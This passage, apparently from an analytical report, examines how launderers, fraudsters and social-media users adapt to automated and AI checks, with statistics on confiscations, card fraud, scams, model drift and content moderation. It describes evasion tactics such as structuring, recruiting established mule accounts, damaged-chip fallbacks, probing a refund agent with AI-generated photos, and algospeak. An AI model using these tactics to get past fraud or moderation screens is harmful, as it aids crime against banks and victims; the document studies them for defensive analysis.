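Both ends of that range imply seizures of about €4.1 billion, roughly 70% more than in 2010–2014 before adjusting for inflation. Whether police seize a larger share of criminal revenue than they used to depends almost entirely on which revenue estimate is used, and Europol warns that no fully reliable data exist.

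The British figures have the same problem. Authorities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland recovered £345.3 million in the year to March 2026, 20% more than the year before, according to the Home Office's *Summary of latest statistics* (2026). They also froze, restrained or seized £1.1 billion, some of which they will have to give back. The Home Office's progress report says there is a realistic possibility that £100 billion a year is laundered through the UK or its companies, but elsewhere gives the figure as hundreds of billions. It also puts the criminal cash generated in the UK at more than £12 billion a year.

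| Compared with | £345 million recovered is |
|---|---|
| £300 billion laundered | 0.1% |
| £100 billion laundered | 0.3% |
| £12 billion of criminal cash | 2.9% |

The largest of these percentages is 25 times the smallest, and none is clearly wrong. The laundering estimates include the proceeds of foreign crimes, which British police may have little chance of recovering, while the cash estimate leaves out crimes such as online fraud.

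In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol argued that the anti-money-laundering system barely affects crime. The confiscation figures are the obvious evidence for this view, since the share confiscated is small with any plausible denominator. A criminal business that loses 2% or 3% of its revenue to the police can treat the loss as a minor expense.

Money laundering controls might cost criminals more than the money that authorities confiscate. The National Crime Agency describes networks that collect cash from drug dealers and other criminals and convert it to cryptocurrency for a fee. Suppose, using invented fees, that a gang with £1 million would pay 5% for this service if banks did no screening, but pays 15% because they do. Screening then costs the gang £100,000 in higher fees, which would not appear in official statistics. A 2% confiscation rate would cost it £20,000 on average.

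Controls might also deter some people from committing a crime, or help the police catch them for something other than laundering. These are reasonable replies to Pol, but they show only that the benefits could be larger than the confiscated sums. Showing that the benefits are large would require evidence on fees or crime rates. In FinCEN's survey, 91% of users called its data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but this doesn't settle the matter because users can't observe the crimes that didn't happen. FinCEN also cautions that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

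The confiscation figures are even weaker evidence about triage, because confiscation also depends on much that happens afterwards. Spotlight on Corruption's *Targeting the "untouchables"* (2025) found that offenders owed £2.8 billion on British confiscation orders, of which the authorities thought only £207 million was recoverable. Nearly half of the debt was interest on old orders for assets that the offenders had hidden. Even a flawless triage agent would do little to reduce this debt, and it wouldn't supply the financial investigators that the Home Office says these cases depend on.

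Launderers' fees would be better evidence of adaptation than confiscations. If launderers discovered that an agent always accepted a certain kind of invoice, moving money would become easier and competition should lower their fees. Police could track these fees by questioning launderers or reading their messages. They would need to compare many similar deals, since fees also vary with the amount, the currency and the risk that the customer is being watched.

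The largest laundering networks may not need to learn which cases a particular bank's agent clears. The National Crime Agency says the Russian-speaking networks targeted by its Operation Destabilise launder tens of billions of dollars a year and bought a bank in Kyrgyzstan to help evade sanctions. Since the operation began, police have arrested 129 people and seized more than £25 million.

### Staying under the threshold

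A fixed reporting threshold, such as the American one of $10,000 for cash, is highly predictable, and offenders respond to it by structuring, which means splitting transactions into amounts too small to trigger a report.

American data suggest that careful criminals trigger cash reports too. In 2025, two-thirds of the main suspects in new IRS criminal investigations had at least one cash report in their name. Many of them probably owned real businesses with large takings, for which avoiding the reports would have been more trouble than it was worth. A cash report may also do no harm to a launderer who mixes illicit cash with genuine takings.

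Cash reports rarely start an investigation, either. About 1% of new IRS investigations began with one, compared with about 10% that began with a suspicious activity report. This is unsurprising because FinCEN received 21.5 million cash reports in the year, and most presumably described ordinary business. Criminals who split deposits to stay under the reporting threshold may be making a mistake, because the splitting itself triggers an alert.

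Authorities sometimes move a reporting threshold, which lets researchers see who was responding to it. In 2025 FinCEN ordered certain businesses near the Mexican border to report much smaller cash transactions than usual. If people are avoiding reports, transactions that clustered just under the old limit should move to just under the new one. They might also move to businesses outside the area the order covers, which would be displacement. Honest customers would have little reason to make either change.

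FinCEN's totals are too broad to show which of these happened. Cash reports rose nationally by a million, or about 5%, in the 2025 fiscal year, and the order probably accounts for some of the increase. Even detailed data on the new reports wouldn't be enough, because FinCEN didn't routinely receive reports of the smaller transactions before the order. Researchers would need the businesses' own records from before and after the order, along with records from similar businesses outside the area.

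The UK has moved a threshold in the other direction. A British bank that suspects a customer's money is criminal can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before moving it, which protects the bank from prosecution. Banks didn't need to ask about amounts below £250, and in January 2023 the government raised that threshold to £1,000 and added an exemption for closing a suspicious customer's account. Banks made fewer requests, but the Home Office saw no marked effect on the value of assets the requests helped to block.

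That value was £273 million in the year to March 2023 and £240 million a year later. It reached a record £383 million in the year to March 2025, according to the *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026) from CILEx Regulation, a regulator of legal professionals. The small requests had evidently contributed little to the total. For anyone setting up a triage agent, this shows that a screen can sometimes examine fewer cases without much loss.

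But the same figures can't show whether criminals started splitting their payments to stay under £1,000, because the totals would not include money moved that way without a request. Those payments would also be hard to notice elsewhere, since a £900 payment looks much like a rent payment.

### Mule accounts with long histories

Better evidence on how launderers choose accounts comes from one British bank. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a study for the think tank RUSI, uses data from Lloyds Banking Group on known mule accounts and on £7.2 million that left them during eight weeks in summer 2024. About 60% of the accounts were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old.

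Westmore and Owen conclude that criminals prefer established accounts to new ones, at least at traditional banks. That may be right, because payments through an old account attract less attention. But the figures alone don't show a preference. Most accounts at traditional banks are old, so criminals who recruited customers at random would also end up with mostly old accounts.

Suppose the bank has a million accounts, 95% of which are more than a year old, and that 1,000 are mule accounts with the ages Westmore and Owen found. (The 95% is a guess, as the study doesn't give the age of ordinary accounts.) Then 600 of the 950,000 older accounts are mules, or about one in 1,600, and 400 of the 50,000 newer ones are, or one in 125. A newer account would be nearly 13 times as likely as an older one to be a mule, so an agent would be right to treat it with more suspicion.

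If the same agent cleared alerts on every account more than a year old, it would miss 600 of the 1,000 mules. A factor such as account age can justify looking harder at one customer without justifying a decision to stop looking at another. Language models that read "customer for eight years, no previous alerts" in a file may miss this distinction, so a bank should test whether they do.

The finding also qualifies the earlier suggestion that an agent should rely more on years of ordinary account history than on an invoice. A launderer can't easily fake eight years of salary payments and supermarket bills, but he can pay or trick someone who has them. If an agent placed great trust in long histories, launderers would have more reason to recruit such people. The bank should therefore give more weight to whether the latest payments fit the history than to its length. This still won't catch every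 case, since many fraud payments are small enough to look normal, as Westmore and Owen point out.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 60% figure. Lloyds funded the study and supplied the data, and Westmore and Owen acknowledge that one bank gives only a partial picture. The data also cover only the mule accounts that Lloyds identified. If its systems flagged new accounts more readily than old ones, as many banks' systems do, they would have found a larger share of the new mule accounts than of the old ones, and the true share of old accounts would be higher than 60%.

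Nearly 28% of the value that arrived in these accounts left within 15 minutes, another 25% left within the hour, and less than 15% was still there after a day. An agent that triages alerts in seconds therefore has an advantage over an analyst with a long queue. British requests for consent take an average of 2.8 days, so they are useful only if the bank holds the payment in the meantime.

Speed also matters after the money has gone. A FinCEN programme contacts foreign authorities on behalf of fraud victims. Its partners froze half of the $363 million reported to the programme in the 2025 fiscal year, and returned $96 million to victims that year, equal to about a quarter of the amount reported.

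### Do launderers move to weaker banks?

More than half of the money leaving the Lloyds mule accounts went by instant bank transfer. Three digital firms received 38% of the value of these transfers, and one of them alone received 20%. Westmore and Owen also cite the British payments regulator's figures on frauds in which criminals trick people into sending them money. In 2023 a group of smaller firms handled about 8% of instant transfers but received 53% of the fraudulent ones.

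The second comparison exaggerates the difference between small and large firms. The regulator chose the smaller firms in this group because they were among the top 20 recipients of fraud, which leaves out small firms with good controls. The concentration is still remarkable. Launderers either know which firms are easier to use or have gradually ended up at those firms as others closed their accounts.

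Experts interviewed for the study thought that some newer firms had weaker controls because they were keen to attract customers. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates them, has reached a similar view and fined one of them. This is evidence about where the money goes, but the data cover only eight weeks, so they can't show whether it moved there over time or whether stricter controls at larger banks were the cause.

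Debit cards accounted for nearly a fifth of the money leaving the mule accounts, and Westmore and Owen expect that share to rise as banks tighten their checks on transfers. The card payments included large amounts to money transfer services, currency exchanges and cryptocurrency exchanges, which fits the idea that launderers use cards to get around the checks. But a very large number of the payments were for food, drink, taxis and other everyday expenses, so some criminals were apparently spending the money rather than laundering it.

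In RUSI's *Surge in 'money mules' raises concern at UK financial watchdog* (2025), Westmore compares the fight against mules to a game of whack-a-mole. The comparison may be fair, but measuring how much mule activity moves to other banks when one bank tightens its screening would require data from several banks, before and after the change.

Banks rarely seem to combine what they know in this way. American law lets them share information about suspected laundering, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. But only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing in the 2025 fiscal year. Some banks may share information without mentioning it in their reports. Even so, a launderer who loses his account at one bank can probably start again at another without the second bank learning why he lost it.

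### Outcomes since AI agents took over triage

None of the official figures above separates cases that an AI agent triaged from the rest. They therefore can't show whether agents have led to more convictions or more confiscated money, or whether launderers have learned to get past them.

The Lithuanian authorities come closest to linking AI with a national trend, attributing much of the growth in reports to better technology at financial firms, including automated monitoring and AI. The number of reports they assigned to analysts for detailed work more than doubled, from 10,026 in 2024 to 21,295 in 2025. This suggests that some of the additional reports were worth examining, but assigning a report to an analyst doesn't show that it was right. The officials were also describing AI in general rather than agents that clear alerts.

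FNBO and the Hong Kong banks reported useful gains in speed and detection, but their figures also don't show whether cases led to convictions or to the recovery of money. Other banks may have published more. An increase in detections could come from better screening or from more crime.

Even if agents had made a large difference, it would be slow to show in convictions. The Home Office thought the measures in its March 2023 plan were unlikely to have affected convictions in 2024, because investigations and trials take so long. Most banks that use agents for triage adopted them after March 2023, so the agents' effect could take until the end of the decade to appear in convictions.

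A bank could find the cases its agent missed sooner by using information from outside its own screening. American police can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for people suspected of money laundering or terrorism. In the 2025 fiscal year they asked about 6,883 people and organisations and received more than 64,000 positive responses. When a name matches one of its customers, the bank could check whether its agent had cleared an earlier alert about that customer, if confidentiality rules allow it.

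Suppose the agent reviewed alerts on 300 of the matched customers in its first year and cleared 30 of them. If it cleared 60 out of 300 in the second year, the increase would be too large to attribute to chance, and the bank should look for something the additional 30 have in common. With only 30 matches a year, a rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance, so smaller banks would have to pool their results. The method would also miss some blind spots, because the police learn many of the names they ask about from banks' reports and would be less likely to ask about a customer whom every bank's agent clears.

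Random checks don't depend on what the police already suspect, and British supervisors have shown how much such checks can find. In the year to March 2024, some of them randomly selected 681 businesses that they had rated as medium or low risk for money laundering. Of these, 142 (21%) were breaking the rules on preventing it, compared with 27% of the firms the supervisors assessed in the usual way. They also decided that 68 of the 681 belonged in a higher risk category. Breaking these rules isn't the same as laundering money, but the supervisors had been giving these firms less attention because of ratings that turned out to be a poor guide.

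## How do fraudsters respond to automated checks on payments and claims?

Payment fraud usually has a victim who complains to the bank, while money laundering rarely does. A cardholder who finds a strange purchase on a statement asks for the money back, so the bank can count the loss and learn which payment its automated checks should have stopped.

The complaint takes time to arrive. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that a real card system blocked 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) points out that formal disputes, called chargebacks, can arrive months later, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the delay for insurance claims at months to years. Even so, a card company learns about far more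 of its misses than a bank's money laundering team does.

### Chip cards in Britain

The switch from magnetic stripes to chips is an unusually well-measured example of how fraudsters respond to a new check. A stripe carries the same data every time, so a criminal who copies it has a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes copied data almost useless. Chip and PIN, which became mandatory in Britain in 2005, made fraud in shops much harder but changed nothing for purchases online or by phone, where nobody inserts a card. The switch was therefore a natural experiment, but it had no control group because shops across the country changed at about the same time.

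At first, fraud appeared to move online. According to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005), losses on remote purchases rose 29%, from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005. The payments industry's trade body said that chips had forced fraudsters online. Losses from all other card fraud fell from £182.4 million to £128.8 million over the same period, so the rise in remote-purchase losses equalled 38% of the fall in other losses.

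But online shopping was growing about as fast. It rose from £6.6 billion in 2001 to £41.2 billion in 2008, an average of 30% a year, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*. Remote fraud could therefore have risen by 29% even if no fraudsters had moved from shops. Over the whole seven years, remote fraud rose by 243% and online shopping by 524%, so losses per pound spent online fell by about 45%. The true fall was probably smaller, because the losses include phone and mail orders, which probably grew more slowly. Some fraudsters may still have moved, since the rate might otherwise have fallen further.

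The evidence for displacement to other countries is clearer. British cards still had magnetic stripes, and criminals copied the stripes for use in places without chip readers. *UK card fraud on the rise*, an article on Risk.net, reports that fraud committed abroad on British cards rose 126% in one year. The table combines figures from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*, Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

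| | Losses from counterfeit cards | Losses on remote purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | £98.6m | £212.7m |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m |
| 2010 | £47.6m | £226.9m |
| 2012 | £42.1m | £245.8m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m |

Counterfeit losses fell by 72% between 2008 and 2010, which the industry attributed to the spread of chip readers abroad. That fits displacement well, since the fraud grew in places that still lacked chip readers and shrank as those places adopted them.

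Remote losses also fell after 2008, when banks were introducing passwords for online purchases. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers, banks changed their terms at the same time to make customers liable for purchases that used the password, and the industry's figures left out losses that banks refused to refund. Part of the fall may therefore reflect losses that shifted from banks to their customers.

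### Damaged chips in America

In October 2015, American card networks pushed shops to install chip readers by making those without one liable for counterfeit fraud. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

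Remote fraud rose by more than in-person fraud fell, but people were also spending more online. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) gives the remote fraud rate as 15.5 cents per $100 in 2015 and 18.7 cents in 2016. Combined with the loss totals, these rates imply that remote spending grew by 11%. At the old fraud rate, that growth would have added about $0.39 billion in losses, a third of the increase. The other $0.78 billion came from the higher rate and is almost equal to the $0.77 billion drop in in-person fraud.

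The remote fraud rate was already rising before chips arrived, so its later growth doesn't show that all the fraud had moved online. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, calculated rates for debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The remote rate rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, and by less than 2 cents over the next two years. Chips don't seem to have sped up the rise on debit cards. Displacement could have been greater on credit cards, which Hayashi's figures don't cover.

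American fraudsters also had less need to move, because they could keep using counterfeit cards. In a Kansas City Fed briefing, Hayashi found that counterfeit fraud on the same debit networks fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose back to 9.1 cents by 2021. A Kansas City Fed update in February 2026 reported a rate of 8.0 cents for 2023. In Australia and France, the counterfeit fraud rate on all cards was about 0.1 cents in 2021.

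A possible reason is that criminals put a deliberately damaged chip on the copied card, so the terminal can't read it and may read the stripe instead. Visa reported a 70% drop in counterfeit fraud between December 2015 and September 2017, according to SecurityWeek. That figure seems to cover shops that had upgraded their equipment, so it would exclude fraud that moved to shops without chip readers, and the period ends before the later rise.

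The fallback exists because honest customers sometimes have broken chips. A bank's AI agent will probably need similar exceptions, such as accepting a scanned invoice when a customer has lost the original, and offenders can claim to have lost it too. Offenders can also keep using a route that is closed later than others. In Australia, cash machines had until the end of 2016 to accept chips, two or three years longer than shops, and King describes how counterfeit fraud continued at the machines in the meantime.

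### Persuading customers to send the money

UK Finance reports that the average loss per case of remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details, fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million. Banks added one-time passcodes to confirm online purchases, so criminals trick cardholders into revealing them.

Criminals can also persuade the customer to make the payment themselves. British banks call this authorised push payment fraud and count it separately from unauthorised fraud, in which somebody else uses the customer's card or account. In some of these scams, the customer means to pay a solicitor or a bank, but the money goes to a criminal. In others, the customer pays the person they intended to pay, but that person is selling a fake investment or a car that doesn't exist.

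| UK losses | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | £744m | £703m |
| Authorised, payment redirected | £160m | £139m |
| Authorised, dishonest payee | £324m | £437m |

Authorised scams made up 35% of losses in 2020 and 45% in 2025. Displacement probably explains only part of the latest rise. Losses to dishonest payees grew by £113 million in 2025, while losses in the other two rows fell by a total of £62 million. Even if all £62 million had moved to dishonest payees, it would account for just over half of the increase.

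Part of the rise may also reflect when and whether people report scams. Victims of a fake investment can take years to realise what happened, so many of the cases counted in 2025 began earlier. British payment firms have had to refund most victims since October 2024, which gives people more reason to come forward. By March 2026, victims had made about 438,300 claims and recovered £316 million, or 88% of the losses the rules cover, according to the payments regulator (PSR, 2026).

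The consumer group Which? (2026) says the rise was particularly sharp for transfers within one bank and transfers abroad, neither of which those rules cover. Scammers may have switched to these transfers because banks have less to lose on them and so check them less carefully. Which? instead blames increasingly sophisticated AI scams, but the totals can't show how many scammers used AI.

The scams continued into 2026. According to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026), they made up more than two-thirds of first-quarter fraud cases in open banking, in which an outside app starts a transfer from the customer's account. The average loss per case was £676.

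The figures from Gerdes and colleagues would not show a similar shift in the United States, because their survey counts only payments that the account holder didn't authorise. A bank that trains its model on the same definition would also miss the shift.

### Payments that look normal because the customer made them

A model trained on account takeovers learns the signs that a stranger is using the account, such as a login from an unfamiliar phone followed by a large transfer. In a scam, customers send the money themselves, using their own phones and passing every identity check. The model may even treat this as strong evidence that the payment is safe, because nearly all such payments in its training data were safe.

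Banks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, which helps catch redirected payments. This check doesn't help much when the customer has the right name for a dishonest seller. UK Finance says customers who trust the payee are likely to ignore warnings. Scammers often start with small amounts so that a later, larger payment looks less unusual. Romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025.

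Sometimes the best evidence is outside the payment data. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering work returned to their bank because the roofers wanted another £15,000. An automated screen would have detected only a second payment to a roofing company, but the roofers had followed the customers and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both men in the van.

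Calls like this one prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025, equal to about a tenth of the amount lost to authorised scams. A bank's agent could ask customers why they are making a payment, but a scammer can coach them on what to answer.

### Fraud models that go out of date

Fraud models get worse at detecting fraud as payments change. Some changes affect only the mix of payments, for example when more people shop by phone. In concept drift, the same kind of payment becomes more or less likely to be fraudulent, as when fraudsters start to copy honest customers.

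Suppose an online shop receives 2,000 orders a week for delivery to parcel lockers, of which 10 are fraudulent. Fraudsters discover that these orders get through and place another 100. Locker orders rise by only 5%, which could easily happen in a busy week, but the share that is fraudulent rises from 0.5% to 5.2%. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that, without labels showing which payments were fraudulent, a firm can detect a change in the orders it receives but not a change in the share that is fraudulent. The shop would probably learn about the fraud when cardholders complained.

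Retraining a fraud-detection model only partly offsets its decline in performance. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), an unchanged model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. Retrained models scored 6% to 10% higher than the unchanged one but also declined. Fraudsters' adaptation may not explain the whole decline, because fraud also became rarer during the test, which tends to lower the F1 score.

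*SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an AI system that reviews risky e-commerce cases and retrains when its seven-day score drops by 5%. After one such update, the score took about a week to recover. Experts supply the new labels, which is faster than waiting for chargebacks, but the system can't learn about frauds that the experts miss.

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested an AI agent on nine weeks of payment data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The sample contained 16,140 transactions, including 813 frauds, and the labels identifying the frauds became available only after a two-week delay. In week 8, a coordinated attack produced 206 low-value frauds, too late for any system to learn from their labels before the test ended.

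| System | Extra frauds caught in the attack (of 206) | Extra high-value frauds caught (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, retrained regularly | 19 | −2 |
| AI agent alone | 79 | −9 |
| AI agent with weekly rule updates | 86 | 6 |

The table compares each system with a conventional model that was trained once and left unchanged. The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Retraining helped little against the new attack because the training data contained nothing like it. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each payment with the customer's recent behaviour, so it could detect unusual activity without earlier examples of that type of fraud. On high-value fraud, the agent alone did worse than the unchanged model, but it did better than that model when given rules drawn from its past misses.

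The results are an encouraging sign that agents can cope with drift, but the fraudsters in the data were not responding to this agent. A fraudster who knew that the agent relied on recent behaviour could make some ordinary payments first, much as romance scammers start with small requests.

A fraud screen can keep missing the same kind of fraud until complaints arrive and the firm acts on them. This may take years for a fake investment and a couple of weeks for stolen cards, which was long enough for the whole attack on Coinbase.

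### What a blocked payment can't teach

Late labels are a smaller problem than missing ones. If the delay is unrelated to both the model's decisions and whether a payment was fraudulent, a firm gets an accurate but outdated picture. If the model's decisions determine which payments get labels, the picture is biased, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), and waiting longer doesn't correct the bias.

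A blocked payment never goes through, so no later dispute can show whether it was fraudulent. Suppose a shop blocks all orders to a freight company's warehouse because 30% of them used to be fraudulent. The fraudsters notice and leave, and the share falls to 1%. The shop keeps turning away honest customers because it can't see the drop without knowing which blocked orders were fraudulent. Calling each cardholder would settle some cases, but it takes time, and a fraudster might answer.

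The operators of a fraud screen learn about many of the frauds it let through, but they learn hardly anything about the honest payments it blocked. In money laundering triage, the mistakes that stay hidden are instead among the cleared cases.

Blocked payments, whose outcomes are unknown, can outnumber payments with known outcomes in a model's training data. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for eBay on 3.91 million blocked payments and 2.06 million with known outcomes. They had a language model write the scoring rule for training, including how to reward decisions on blocked payments. At a setting that caught 80% of fraud by value, 55% of the money the new system blocked was fraudulent, compared with 47% for eBay's existing model.

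For the blocked payments, the language model relied mainly on the risk score from eBay's newest fraud model, and that score is still a prediction. If the newest model wrongly rates a group of honest customers as risky, the new system may learn to do the same. The test can't show whether this happens, because measuring accuracy requires payments with known outcomes. Letting a small random sample of suspicious payments through would provide some of those outcomes.

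The existing model's results also varied widely from month to month. At the same 80% setting, 61% of the money it blocked was fraudulent in April 2026 but only 19% in May. Qu and colleagues attribute such swings to changes in the mix of fraud. A firm that tested its screen only in April would have trusted it far too much.

AI agents can also mistake past decisions for the truth. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers who were stealing orders from a simulated company. It labeled couriers as thieves if the company had removed them or confirmed a theft, and built a model that matched those labels very well. But only the theft labels were reliable, presumably because some couriers whom the company left alone were also stealing. A high score on such labels can therefore show only that the model agrees with the company's past decisions. The instructions had recommended using this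 history, so the test doesn't show that the agent would have chosen it unprompted.

### AI-made photos, receipts and identities

The victim of a false refund or insurance claim is the firm that runs the check. If a shop refunds a customer for a vase that never broke, no cardholder complains, and the shop may never find out. In this respect, false claims are more like money laundering than card fraud. Gerdes and colleagues' survey excludes customers who falsely say a purchase never arrived, and UK Finance's categories don't separate AI-made documents from other fakes.

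The evidence on AI-made identities is also weak. In the foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, say that criminals use deepfakes and invented identities to open accounts, and that they get past identity checks with "selfie injections", which replace the camera images sent to an app with fake ones. The companies give no figures for these methods.

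The closest category in UK Finance's data shows no surge. In 2025, UK Finance recorded 21,141 cases in which criminals used stolen or fake documents to open card accounts in other people's names, 13% fewer than in 2024. Losses fell by 17% to £16.1 million. But these figures include only frauds that succeeded and that somebody noticed. An account in the name of a person who doesn't exist would probably not appear, since nobody would receive an unexpected bill.

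There are still good reasons to expect AI to make false claims easier. A dishonest customer used to have to damage something, edit a photo skilfully, or reuse an old picture that the shop might recognise from another claim. An image generator can now produce a new cracked vase or restaurant receipt for each claim at almost no cost.

Automated checks make it easier for fraudsters to test what will be accepted. Suppose a shop's AI agent refunds claims under £50 if the photo looks convincing. A fraudster with 20 accounts could submit 20 different pictures and learn within minutes which kinds of damage the agent accepts. A refusal would raise little suspicion, because honest customers also send poor photos.

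As with forged invoices, the firm would do better to rely on evidence the claimant can't produce alone. A shop can ask for the broken vase back, and an insurer can call the garage that supposedly repaired the car. For a £20 vase, the return postage might cost more than it saves, so the shop could reasonably accept some false claims.

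## How do users and organised groups adapt to AI content moderation?

Someone who posts a video that breaks a platform's rules often risks only the video and can post a slightly different one a minute later, whereas a fraudster who sends fake photos to a shop's refund agent risks losing an account. Many of the people who adapt to AI moderation also aren't trying to break the rules. They have had a post wrongly removed by AI, or heard of someone who has, and want to keep their next post up.

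### Moderating 42 billion videos a quarter

TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, and TikTok removed about 0.4% of them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The table also includes figures for the two previous quarters from the South African site IT-Online.

| | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 175.3 million | 184.0 million | 188.3 million |
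| Share that automated systems detected | 87.0% | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| Videos later reinstated | 8.4 million | 8.8 million | 6.3 million |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

According to IT-Online, about 6 million of TikTok's removals in early 2026 did not come from automated detection, down from 23 million a quarter earlier. Either TikTok moved a lot of work from people to machines within three months, or it changed how it counts. The share of removals it reversed stayed the same, which is mildly reassuring.

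Reinstatements undercount mistakes, though, because many users never appeal. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one removal in ten was wrong. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the share of correct removals at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. If TikTok's systems were also right 91% of the time, about 17 million of its removals in the spring were mistakes, and it reversed just over a third of them.

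Meta also uses AI for triage. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, its language models take posts out of the queue for human review when the company is sure that they break no rule. A bank would call this clearing an alert. Someone who wants to post forbidden material would gain most from learning what leads the models to clear a post.

AI's share of content moderation is growing quickly. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI did half of Meta's content review in June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) describes a plan for AI to do more than 90% of the review work for certain formats by the end of the year, which is a narrower goal than replacing 90% of the staff, as Hutchinson's headline puts it.

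In March, Meta (2026) said that AI would take on repetitive reviews and areas where offenders constantly change their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. The AI will therefore face the people most likely to study how it makes decisions. Meta seems to think it can correct a model faster than it can retrain thousands of contractors. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only once it consistently beats current methods. People still make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account.

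Meta's employees and spokespeople disagree about how well its AI moderation works. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews in which employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages. A model that is very good at detecting nudity in English-language posts could do badly on Swahili satire and still make fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall.

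### Cheap attempts and published rules

Platforms publish their rules and usually tell users when they have broken one, whereas a launderer has to guess at a bank's policy. In a filing with California's attorney general, TikTok says it notifies people when it removes their content, gives the reason and offers an appeal. People can also appeal if TikTok leaves a video up but won't recommend it to others. This matters because users might otherwise think that a video nobody sees has evaded moderation.

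The reasons platforms give for removing content are often general. Under EU law, large platforms must send their moderation decisions to a public database. One entry, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), records that TikTok removed content in May after somebody reported it. The entry gives harassment and bullying as the ground and explains what that rule forbids. A user given this explanation learns which rule was applied but may have to guess which words or images led to the removal. Because each attempt takes almost no effort, guessing is a practical way to find out.

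Testing a moderation system is riskier for some users than for others. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) notes that suppression costs creators income, and raises the question of how they can earn a living if the platform keeps hiding their work. A creator with one established account stands to lose much more from a failed test than a spammer with a hundred new ones. Honest users may therefore become overcautious, while people with disposable accounts can experiment.

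### Writing for people but not for machines

Users adapt to moderation with what they call algospeak, which is words, spellings or symbols that other people will understand but that they hope moderation software won't detect. *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper on hate speech research, gives examples such as "unalive" for killing or suicide and "seggs" for sex. Users of algospeak want as many people as possible to understand it, whereas a dog whistle hides a political message from other people.

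Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, credit some of the earliest formal research on algospeak to Steen, Yurechko and Klug, who collected 70 examples in 2023 by interviewing content creators. Interviews are a good way to learn which words creators use and why, but they can't show whether those words evade moderation, since the creators don't know that themselves.

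A creator who writes "unalive" and sees the video stay up can't tell whether it would have stayed up with "suicide" too. The coded word is easy to use, so the creator has little reason to test the plain one, and other users will copy what seems to work. Some people could easily end up avoiding words that no filter blocks. *Stronger Together* includes a possible example in users who write "Leon Skum" instead of Elon Musk, since it is hard to believe that a large platform blocks Musk's name. Users have other reasons to avoid a name, such as mockery, so the example doesn't prove that they fear a filter. Researchers could measure how common needless avoidance is by posting matched videos with and without the coded word and comparing how many people see them.

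People with harmful aims use the same methods. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes communities that encourage eating disorders, whose members respelled some of their terms after platforms banned them. They also communicate through pictures and sounds that seem innocent to outsiders and that a text filter can't detect. The meanings change quickly as members pick up new references. The paper proposes new datasets and doesn't measure how much content gets past moderation, but it explains well why banning more words may achieve little.

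Harmful users can also hide among people who use coded language for legitimate reasons. Suppose 1,000 posts a day use a coded word for suicide. In 950, people are grieving, seeking help or discussing the news, and in the other 50 they are encouraging others to harm themselves. Blocking the word would remove 19 legitimate posts for each harmful one. The legitimate users would then invent another word, and the harmful users could adopt it too.

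A language model that reads the whole post should moderate much better than a list of banned words. If it also wrongly removes fewer posts, honest users will have less reason to use coded language, and people who still use it will stand out more.

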